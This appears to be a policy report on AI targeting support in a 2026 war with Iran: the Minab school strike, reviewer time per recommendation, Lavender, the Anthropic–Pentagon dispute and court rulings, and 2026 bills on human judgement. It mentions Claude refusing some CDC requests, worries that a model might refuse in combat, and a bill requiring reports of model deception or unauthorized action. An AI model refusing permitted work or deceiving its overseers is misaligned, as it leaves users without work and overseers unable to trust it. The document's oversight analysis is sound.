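Image software scores each detection, and someone decides how high the score must be for an analyst to see that detection. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are rocket launchers, a strict threshold might flag 32 vehicles, 30 of them launchers, and miss the other 20 launchers. A loose threshold might flag 120 vehicles, of which 45 are launchers and 75 are not. A commander who fears missing a launcher will prefer the loose threshold, which is reasonable only if there are enough analysts to remove the 75 false detections. A threshold would not have protected the school, because the site came from a database rather than a detection.

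When nominating targets, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. They could have left sites with old records for a later wave. Ships and crews may leave a base once the war has started, which is a reason to strike them early, but it is a much weaker reason to strike a separate building whose use nobody had confirmed in years.

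United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target in the Minab school strike. The Intercept (2026) quotes a description of the usual practice, which is to corroborate a target with other intelligence and examine it in as near to real time as possible. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a finding that targeting officials had used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed the school's brightly painted walls, football pitch and play markings. Imagery from 2019 should have shown them too, so the officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or nobody looked at it closely.

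Soldiers can be good at spotting visible faults. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, they noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. At times they also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. Stale data is harder to notice because an old label looks the same on the screen as a new one. The cadets in the West Point experiment could at least compare the machine's answer with a picture of the aircraft.

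**Estimating civilian harm.** The department used to have teams that mapped schools, hospitals and homes around proposed targets and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review would at least have put the site before people whose job was to check for civilians, though the officials said it was unclear whether it would have raised questions about the school.

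A commander who approves a list of several hundred sites makes a different judgement from one who examines each site. Officials have not said publicly whether anyone examined this site individually before it was approved, or whether the approver could see the date of the intelligence.

Cancelling a strike requires someone to receive new information in time and have the authority to act on it. For a fixed building, this is easiest before launch, when staff can order a new satellite image and compare it with the old one. Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

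Some department personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The most urgent step would then have been to find other sites with equally old records before the next day's strikes, but it is not known whether anyone did. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. This suggests such a check was technically possible. The function could also strengthen the habit that worried the investigators if officers now assume that the software will catch every stale record.

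### An illustrative example: 1,000 recommendations in a shift

This example uses invented numbers, and the error rate is not an estimate for Maven. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them (10 per cent) are wrong. Ten reviewers working a 12-hour shift without breaks have 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes per recommendation.

Assume for simplicity that they never reject a correct recommendation.

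| | Reviewers catch half the errors | Reviewers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 50 | 10 |
| Total approved | 950 | 910 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The log would show a human approval for every strike in both cases.

According to Probasco, Army leaders have hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, ten reviewers would have 36 seconds for each decision. A cell of 20 would have 72 seconds if all 20 did nothing else.

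Better software helps less if commanders respond by asking for more targets. If the error rate halves to 5 per cent but the number of recommendations doubles to 2,000, 100 of them will still be wrong, and the original ten reviewers will have only 3.6 minutes for each recommendation.

Having two people check every target also cuts the time for each check to 3.6 minutes. If each reviewer catches half the errors, and their misses are independent, 25 wrong recommendations get through instead of 50. But at Minab, a second reviewer with only the main database would also have seen the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

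The reviewers would do better to divide their time unevenly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 recommendations rest on fresh imagery and 100 on records that nobody has verified for years. If the reviewers spend three minutes on each of the 900, they have 45 minutes left for each of the others, which is enough to obtain a second source or check whether the building has a website, as the school in Minab did. The software would have to show the age of its data, and commanders would have to accept that some of the 100 would not be ready in time.

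### Israel's Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza had already started an argument about how long people spend reviewing each recommendation. Its military used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports about Lavender, people spent 20 seconds on each recommendation. At that rate, the ten reviewers in the example would finish all 1,000 recommendations in about 33 minutes and would hardly have time to open a second source for any of them.

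Kahn and colleagues dispute those reports, relying on a 2024 article by Dwoskin, and point instead to the confidence level that commanders required of the system. Their evidence is fairly thin, since they deal with the matter in a footnote and describe the wider controversy as outside their paper's scope. The experiment with Israeli personnel found no automation bias, but it gives them only limited support because it left out the pressures of wartime work.

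Both explanations could be partly right, and they call for different corrections. If operators had only seconds, Israel needed more reviewers or fewer recommendations. If commanders had set the required confidence too low, an operator could have spent an hour on a name, applied the rule correctly and still approved a strike on the wrong person. To tell how much each problem contributed, investigators would need the review logs, the thresholds in force at the time and a later check of who the targets really were.

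## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Maven's text functions have run on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Department of Defense insisted that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban on its products. The government later filed its internal record on a public court docket, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes much of it in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

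### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. While the two limits were in force, the department's security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

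That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was by then exchanging draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later called for an update of Directive 3000.09. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to an Anthropic official who was there, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk,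 or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and said no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day. It had 30 days to appeal to the department, which left the exclusion in place.

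### Who should decide

The department bases its argument on democratic control. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, the law already limits what soldiers may do, and a supplier's terms add limits that no voter approved. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarizes a brief it filed in support of the government. The brief adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

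Michael gave the most concrete example in a sworn declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and no crew with that little time could make such a call.

Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond the usage limits, and Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But someone would have to interpret even a fixed limit, for example by deciding whether Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covered a weapon with a human on the loop. The department is right that a company should not settle such questions during an operation.

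Anthropic argued partly from reliability, with Amodei telling Michael that Claude was not dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess the department's expertise. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

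The "all lawful uses" clause does not address reliability. An order to search a valley for rocket launchers can be lawful even if the language model used for the search would often mistake fuel trucks for launchers. A developer knows unusually well how its model fails, but it is also an interested party, so the sensible response to Amodei's claim would have been to test Claude on the disputed tasks.

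Anthropic also argued that a supplier may decline work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. That offer is the best answer to Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, because it shows the company was not trying to stop the department from going elsewhere. Besides its technical reasons, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that would remain even if Claude became reliable enough for the uses it had ruled out.

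### What each limit can do on a classified network

A contract term is a promise between the parties. A usage policy is a supplier's list of banned uses, and it binds a customer only if a contract includes it. In this case, the companies whose platforms provided Claude to the department had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Technical safeguards work on the software itself. All three kinds of limit can be compared using Lin's account of "Claude Gov", the version for national security users.

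| Limit | What it can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term or usage policy | Gives the supplier grounds to object, sue or end the contract | Cannot block a use, and the supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Training | Makes the model refuse some requests wherever it runs | The model knows only what users and connected software give it |
| Monitoring | Records a risk score for each prompt | Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene |
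| A new version | Can behave differently from the old one | The department tests it and decides whether to install it |

Anthropic can detect some harmful activity on its commercial service as it happens and sometimes step in. But it cannot see the prompts on the department's systems, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it.

Suppose an analyst asks Claude to rank eleven vehicles by how closely they match reports of a rocket launcher. The ranking is decision support if an officer then reviews it, but it is part of an autonomous attack if other software sends the top vehicle's coordinates straight to an armed drone. Claude might receive the same request in both cases. Training could make it refuse an explicit instruction to choose a target and fire, but not a request whose purpose it cannot determine. The usage policy would forbid the second arrangement, but Anthropic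 would probably not find out about it.

### The companies that accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence about the safeguard because he was describing a competitor on the day he lost a customer. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI's layer runs inside the classified network, whether it can block a request, and whether the department can switch it off.

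The department made agreements with more AI companies in May 2026. If it followed Hegseth's January memorandum, each agreement contains the "any lawful use" clause. That clause sets no standard of human control, so it allows a weapon to attack without a person approving the target wherever the law does. A company may have negotiated stricter terms in an annex or a definition, and the armed services committees would need the full text of each agreement to find out.

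### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

The California case concerned a procurement law, passed by Congress in 2010, that covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

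The Washington case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department.

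The D.C. Circuit majority considered training restrictions into Claude to be manipulation of its design, whatever Anthropic's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

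Two incidents supported that worry. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other incident concerned a military operation overseas. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude there. Lin describes a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and says that Anthropic then did nothing to stop the use and Amodei told the department he had no objection. This is thin evidence that Claude would fail in battle, but it was enough for the appeals court because, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out, the court asked only whether Hegseth's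 judgement was reasonable.

By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied on Anthropic's control of training and the theoretical possibility of updates. The department tests each new version before installing it. Those tests should catch a model that refuses whole categories of work, but they could miss a refusal that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

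At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The description is fair, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. The point also helps Anthropic, because if nobody can predict whether Claude will refuse an order in a crisis, it is hard to be confident about which vehicles it would attack on its own.

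The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation supports Lin's finding of retaliation, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The appeals court thought the cause was the rejected contract term. The timing partly supports this, since Hegseth issued his ultimatum before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the clause. But a rejected term explains only why a customer would change suppliers, not why the department would tell every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute.

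As a result, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse predicted that the full court would take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). He bases this on three major cases since 2018, a small number to forecast from.

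### Contracts as a safeguard for human judgement

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have put a person in charge of any strike. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so it could have bought a model without the limits from another company. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and only for as long as both want the deal. The supplier also cannot see whether the military is complying.

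Anthropic's limit, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, would also have left out much of the problem, because it does not apply when a person approves the strike. It would not cover an officer who approves 120 strikes in a shift without checking them, or the attack that destroyed the school in Minab, which people approved.

The "any lawful use" clause makes Congress's role more important because it leaves the law as the main outside limit on how the department uses a model. A lasting rule on human approval requires legislation, and some of the bills introduced after the dispute would create one.

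The designation also tested an oversight tool that Congress already had. Under the 2010 law, the secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent committees six identical notices that discussed no such measures. The committees could have noticed the omission without technical training and demanded the missing section in March, months before Lin ruled.

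Anthropic can explain how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, but it cannot say how officers used it in Iran. Committees also need to ask the department and its contractors for the prompts, the monitor's risk scores and the results of tests before installation. A committee that called only the AI companies to testify would learn little about whether anyone had checked a particular target.

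The appeals court's ruling may make suppliers less candid. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk a national security designation. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Other companies that doubt their models' reliability therefore have a reason to hide those doubts from the committees that would want to hear them. Congress could amend the 2018 law so that a restriction a supplier openly discloses does not count as manipulation. It could also require every supplier of military AI to report known failures to the department and the committees, and leave the department free to buy elsewhere.

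## The 2026 bills that would write human judgement into law

Existing law contains few rules about what a person must do before approving a strike. Congress has mostly asked the Defense Department for committees and plans. For example, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard method for assessing the models the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

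In June and July 2026, members of both chambers proposed firmer rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee put some in its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, the House committee told the department to widen its directive, and several members introduced separate bills. None had become law by early December. The proposals have similar titles but differ on basic matters, such as whether they cover software that only recommends targets.

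### The Senate committee's text

The Senate committee's version of the NDAA is Senate Bill 4784 (2026). Section 1653 would set requirements for human oversight of the use of force, and nearby sections would cover autonomous weapons policy and forbidden uses of AI. The central requirement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), is that the department ensure that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that its systems let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."

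The first phrase comes from Directive 3000.09. Once it was in law, a future secretary could not delete it but could still decide what "appropriate" means. The committee added design rules to make the standard more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

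Small Wars Journal (2026) treats these rules as the work of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. The Arms Control Association's fuller account traces most of the text to a bill of 8 June by Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the defence appropriations subcommittee. The committee's Republican majority accepted that text and added substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

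Kelly introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. It defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the circumstances in which the weapon is operating, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. Testers could check each of these abilities, which makes the definition more useful than the directive's undefined standard.

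However, the duties to allow supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company could build a drone that cannot receive any signal after launch, so that an enemy cannot jam it. Nobody could supervise that drone or call it back, and the company could argue that the duties do not apply because supervision was never appropriate for such a design. Kelly's design rules also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Members comparing drafts of the final act should look for both qualifiers.

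The Senate text would also write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The department's director of operational testing would have to ensure that systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With less money and more weapons to examine, the office would have to take longer or be less thorough.

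Another provision would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill would cover cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The department would then learn about wrong recommendations that officers caught, which a log of strikes would omit. The bill would also have the department model its reporting on aviation safety systems and let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

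MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House bill contains a similar program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation. Advocates also support the idea, and Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* lists the repository among the Senate draft's important steps. Because both chambers' bills include such a program, it is more likely than most provisions to survive the negotiations.

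The committee also wants to forbid some uses of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban depends on the same undefined phrase, even though it looks stronger than a design rule. At the same time, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Arms Control Association describes its text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons.

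### The House instruction on decision support

The House committee would have the department extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. The directive probably doesn't cover these systems when they run in a command post. *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, likewise describes the House version as requiring updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

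This provision is aimed more directly at software like Maven than any other in the two NDAA bills. If the directive's existing duties applied to Maven, the department would have to test it under realistic conditions, make its controls clear to trained operators and certify their training. A realistic test could include target records that are years out of date. Such a test, run before the strike on the school in Minab, might have shown that some staff expected the software to flag outdated intelligence.

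The weakness is that the department would write the new rules itself. It could extend the directive to decision-support software but exempt any whose recommendations a person approves, which would be nearly all of it.

The instruction is probably still in the bill the House passed. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains that the House started from the committee's text and allowed 320 floor amendments, so the instruction stayed in unless one of those removed or changed it. Two days after the vote, the House had not published the text it passed. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) tracks the proposed amendments, and a member who wants to rely on the instruction would need to check it against the ones the House adopted. Negotiators could also move the instruction into the report that accompanies the final act, where it would no longer legally bind the department.

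### Bills from Schiff, Gillibrand and Beyer

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets. The bill would require the department to name a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. That commander would be accountable and would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control".

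The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system, who could be a general far from the operations room. Because he can be responsible for a whole class of engagements, he might exercise his judgement once, when he approves a type of target, and never see the individual targets. Naming him makes it easy to assign blame but does little to improve the decision of the officer at the screen.

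The HALO Act also has more practical requirements. A weapon would have to show its operators, in real time or nearly so, the quality and sufficiency of the data it is using. The bill would also restore a version of the rule on lost communications that the department dropped from the directive in 2023. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link would be barred from attacking targets that an operator had not already selected. It is unclear whether choosing a class of target, such as "rocket launchers", before take-off would count as selecting the targets.

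The HALO Act exempts systems that only identify potential targets, as well as anything that is not a weapon system. Its main requirements therefore probably don't apply to Maven. If so, an officer using Maven in a command post would not get the warnings about poor data that Schiff would guarantee to a tank crew.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, does cover such software. She introduced it on 2 June as the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would create a category of "high-consequence" AI that expressly includes combining intelligence and recommending targets for lethal operations. Before the department could use such a system in a mission, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to determine in writing that it meets the bill's requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review,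 a list of known limitations, and logs good enough to support an investigation.

The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 48 hours afterwards. But the duty would apply to each category of application, not each system, so once the department had notified the committees about "target recommendation", it might introduce more products of that kind without another notice.

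Gillibrand's bill would also ban most autonomous weapons. Its exceptions include supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base, and the secretary would have to certify each excepted weapon to Congress 30 days before fielding it. For any other autonomous weapon, such as a drone that searches a valley for launchers, the secretary could ask Congress for permission, which would require a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The Senate could debate the resolution for no more than ten hours, and the permission would expire after three years. The present directive lets a weapon go ahead if three officials agree, without a vote in Congress.

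The bill has two drafting problems. It lists semi-autonomous weapons among its exceptions but attaches conditions to every exception, so even an ordinary homing missile would need the secretary's certification. It also allows an excepted weapon to be "developed" only if the secretary certifies that it has completed operational testing, but a weapon has to be developed before it can be tested. Gillibrand could fix the second problem by applying the testing condition only to fielding and use.

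One of the bill's less noticed sections would require any company that provides the department with a leading AI model to report serious security breaches within 72 hours and newly found dangerous behaviour, such as deception or unauthorized action, within seven days. The secretary would then have seven days to inform the committees. Because the duty would apply to every such company, any one of them could more safely admit doubts about its model after the Anthropic ruling.

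The shortest proposal is H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 16 July with two other Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, and a Republican, Tom Barrett. The bill covers any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", a term it does not define.

For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to use "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" to verify every target of such a system. This is the only text that specifies what a person must do before a strike. An analyst who matches the truck to an intercepted radio call would clearly comply.

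However, the phrase "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" would allow data that is partly AI-generated, and Beyer's bill does not require the second source to be recent or independent. People, not AI, produced the record that listed the Minab school as a military site, so an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the old database might have satisfied the bill. Replacing the phrase with "current and independent of the first source" would do more to prevent a similar strike.

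Beyer's bill would let the department choose between "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, so oversight alone would be enough. The bill requires a single report to Congress, which must describe how far the new procedures prevented or delayed the use of force. The report would not have to show how many of the prevented strikes would have been mistakes, so Congress could learn how much the procedures hindered the use of force without being able to judge their benefit.

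Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed another bill. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the proposals by Slotkin and the other Democratic senators.

| Text | Systems covered | Human act required | Exceptions | Records and notice | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's NDAA | Autonomous weapons and military AI | "Appropriate" judgement, with supervision and a way to stop the system | Probably those in the directive's review, which it codifies | Target-selection data and logic; incident repository | Senior review and operational testing |
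| Kelly, S. 4682 | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Ability to supervise and stop force, where the design makes this appropriate | Supervised interceptors | Target data, logic and operator actions; regular reports and briefings | No fielding of unsupervised weapons without a test certificate |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets | A designated commander exercises discretion, judgement and control | Identification-only systems, non-weapons and some urgent defences | Target data, logic and operator actions; reports twice a year | Senior reviews; the secretary must stop using non-compliant systems |
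| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | High-consequence AI, including target recommendation; autonomous weapons | An accountable person keeps the practical ability to override | Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised local defence, with conditions | Logs; 15 days' notice of a new category | Written senior approval; a vote of Congress for most autonomous weapons |
| Beyer, H.R. 9729 | Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems | Oversight or approval, plus a second-source check for five years | Missile defence and other interceptors | One report after a year; no log | No certificate or penalty |

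The four separate bills rely on officials to refuse a certificate or an approval. None imposes fines or withholds money from the department if it breaks the rules. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because the secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system he could not declare compliant. Yet the same section calls for him to justify any "continued use" while he fixes the problem, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate stop. He would also be judging his own department. Congress could add a financial penalty, as the Senate committee did in two sections of Senate Bill 4784 that limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering.

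### Thirty seconds to approve a target

Suppose an officer in a command post has 30 seconds to approve or refuse a strike. Software has labelled a truck as a rocket launcher, and his screen shows the label, a score and an estimate of civilian harm.

None of these texts sets a minimum time, so none forbids the approval merely because it took 30 seconds.

Beyer's bill would forbid the approval if the officer had only the software's recommendation. The officer, or another commander or operator using the system, must have checked the truck against a second source. If a colleague has already matched the truck to a radio intercept, the officer can give approval in 30 seconds and still comply.

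Gillibrand's bill would forbid it until a senior official had approved the software in writing. It is unclear whether the bill would allow it after that. The officer must have the "practical ability" to override the system and the information needed to understand its recommendation, as far as that is technically feasible. A refuse button gives the officer that ability in a narrow sense, but a critic could reasonably reply that an officer with a score and half a minute to decide has no practical way of knowing when to press it.

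Schiff's bill would probably allow the approval, because software in a command post is not a weapon system. The bill would apply if the same software ran in a tank's fire-control computer. The training and controls for the software would then have to require the crew to analyse its output. Whether anyone can do that in 30 seconds depends on what the screen shows.

Kelly's bill probably allows it as well, because the officer can stop the strike and the duty to give him enough information applies only as far as practicable. The answer is unclear under the Senate committee's text, since somebody would first have to decide whether 30 seconds permits an "appropriate" level of judgement. The House instruction would leave the matter to rules that the department has yet to write.

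A fixed minimum time would be a poor solution, because two minutes may be more than enough for a warship at sea and far too little for a building in a city. The HALO Act has the start of a better one in a clause providing that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject the system's suggestions. Changing "may" to "shall", and extending the clause to command-post software, would require the department to test for both.

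In a hypothetical test of this kind, officers might review 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. If they caught 6 of the errors when given 30 seconds per recommendation and 16 when given three minutes, the department would know that 30 seconds was not enough for that task. Commanders could still accept the risk in an emergency, but they would know how large it was, and Congress could know too.

### Nuclear weapons

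The President alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no statute requires another official to agree. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the President's nuclear decisions. This declaration is weaker than a prohibition. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing those decisions, but a new administration can replace a posture review.

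Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a bipartisan group, sought a binding ban in 2023, and the Senate committee has now taken it up. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would categorically forbid the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

That wording covers the decision but not the work that leads up to it. Suppose warning software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles, and the President has a few minutes to respond. The Senate's rule is met because he makes the decision, even though he is acting on a false report from the software. The rule is also met if AI drew up the list of targets he chose from.

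Gillibrand's bill would close the second gap by forbidding the use of AI to select nuclear targets. Her definition of high-consequence AI also mentions nuclear command, control and communications, so warning software might need senior approval and notice to Congress. The HALO Act addresses the first gap with language close to the 2022 review. It would forbid using AI to remove a human from the chain for actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions, so a person would have to be in the chain between the warning software and the President.

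The launch ban is the easiest of these rules to pass, because it would not take away anything the department has said it wants. The rule on informing the President would be more valuable, since a false warning is a more plausible danger than an AI with launch authority. It would also be harder to apply, because an analyst who forwards every alert within ten seconds is still formally in the chain, as is an officer who approves every strike.

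### Objections, and the administration's position

Opponents of such rules can argue, sometimes correctly, that checks take time and that an enemy without them will shoot first. If a launcher will leave in half an hour, a five-minute second-source check still leaves the commander 25 minutes, but a 40-minute check lets the launcher get away, and it may fire again. The argument is much weaker for fixed sites such as the school in Minab, because planners could have checked the record behind that target before the war began. A rule could require more checking for buildings than for moving launchers. Beyer's bill does not make this distinction, while Gillibrand's requirements apply "as appropriate to the application", which permits the distinction but leaves the department to make it.

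The second objection is that missiles can arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot at them. All four separate bills make some allowance for this, but the allowances differ in important ways.

- Beyer's bill exempts missile defence completely. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was operating a missile-defence system, so none of the bill's duties would have applied to it.
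- Kelly's protects interceptors only if human supervision remains part of how they work.
- The HALO Act exempts urgent defences only if death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. With so many friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, such deaths were arguably foreseeable, and Patriot might have lost the exemption.
- Gillibrand's allows supervised defence of crewed ships and occupied bases, and the interception of surface-to-air missiles. A space-based interceptor that chose its own targets, like the one Emil Michael described to the Senate, seems to fall outside both and would need a vote of Congress.

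Schiff's condition is the most sensible of these, because it distinguishes shooting at missiles over an empty sea from shooting at them among friendly aircraft. But the clause needs rewording, because its list of exempt systems ends with "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but as written the exemption could cover drones themselves.

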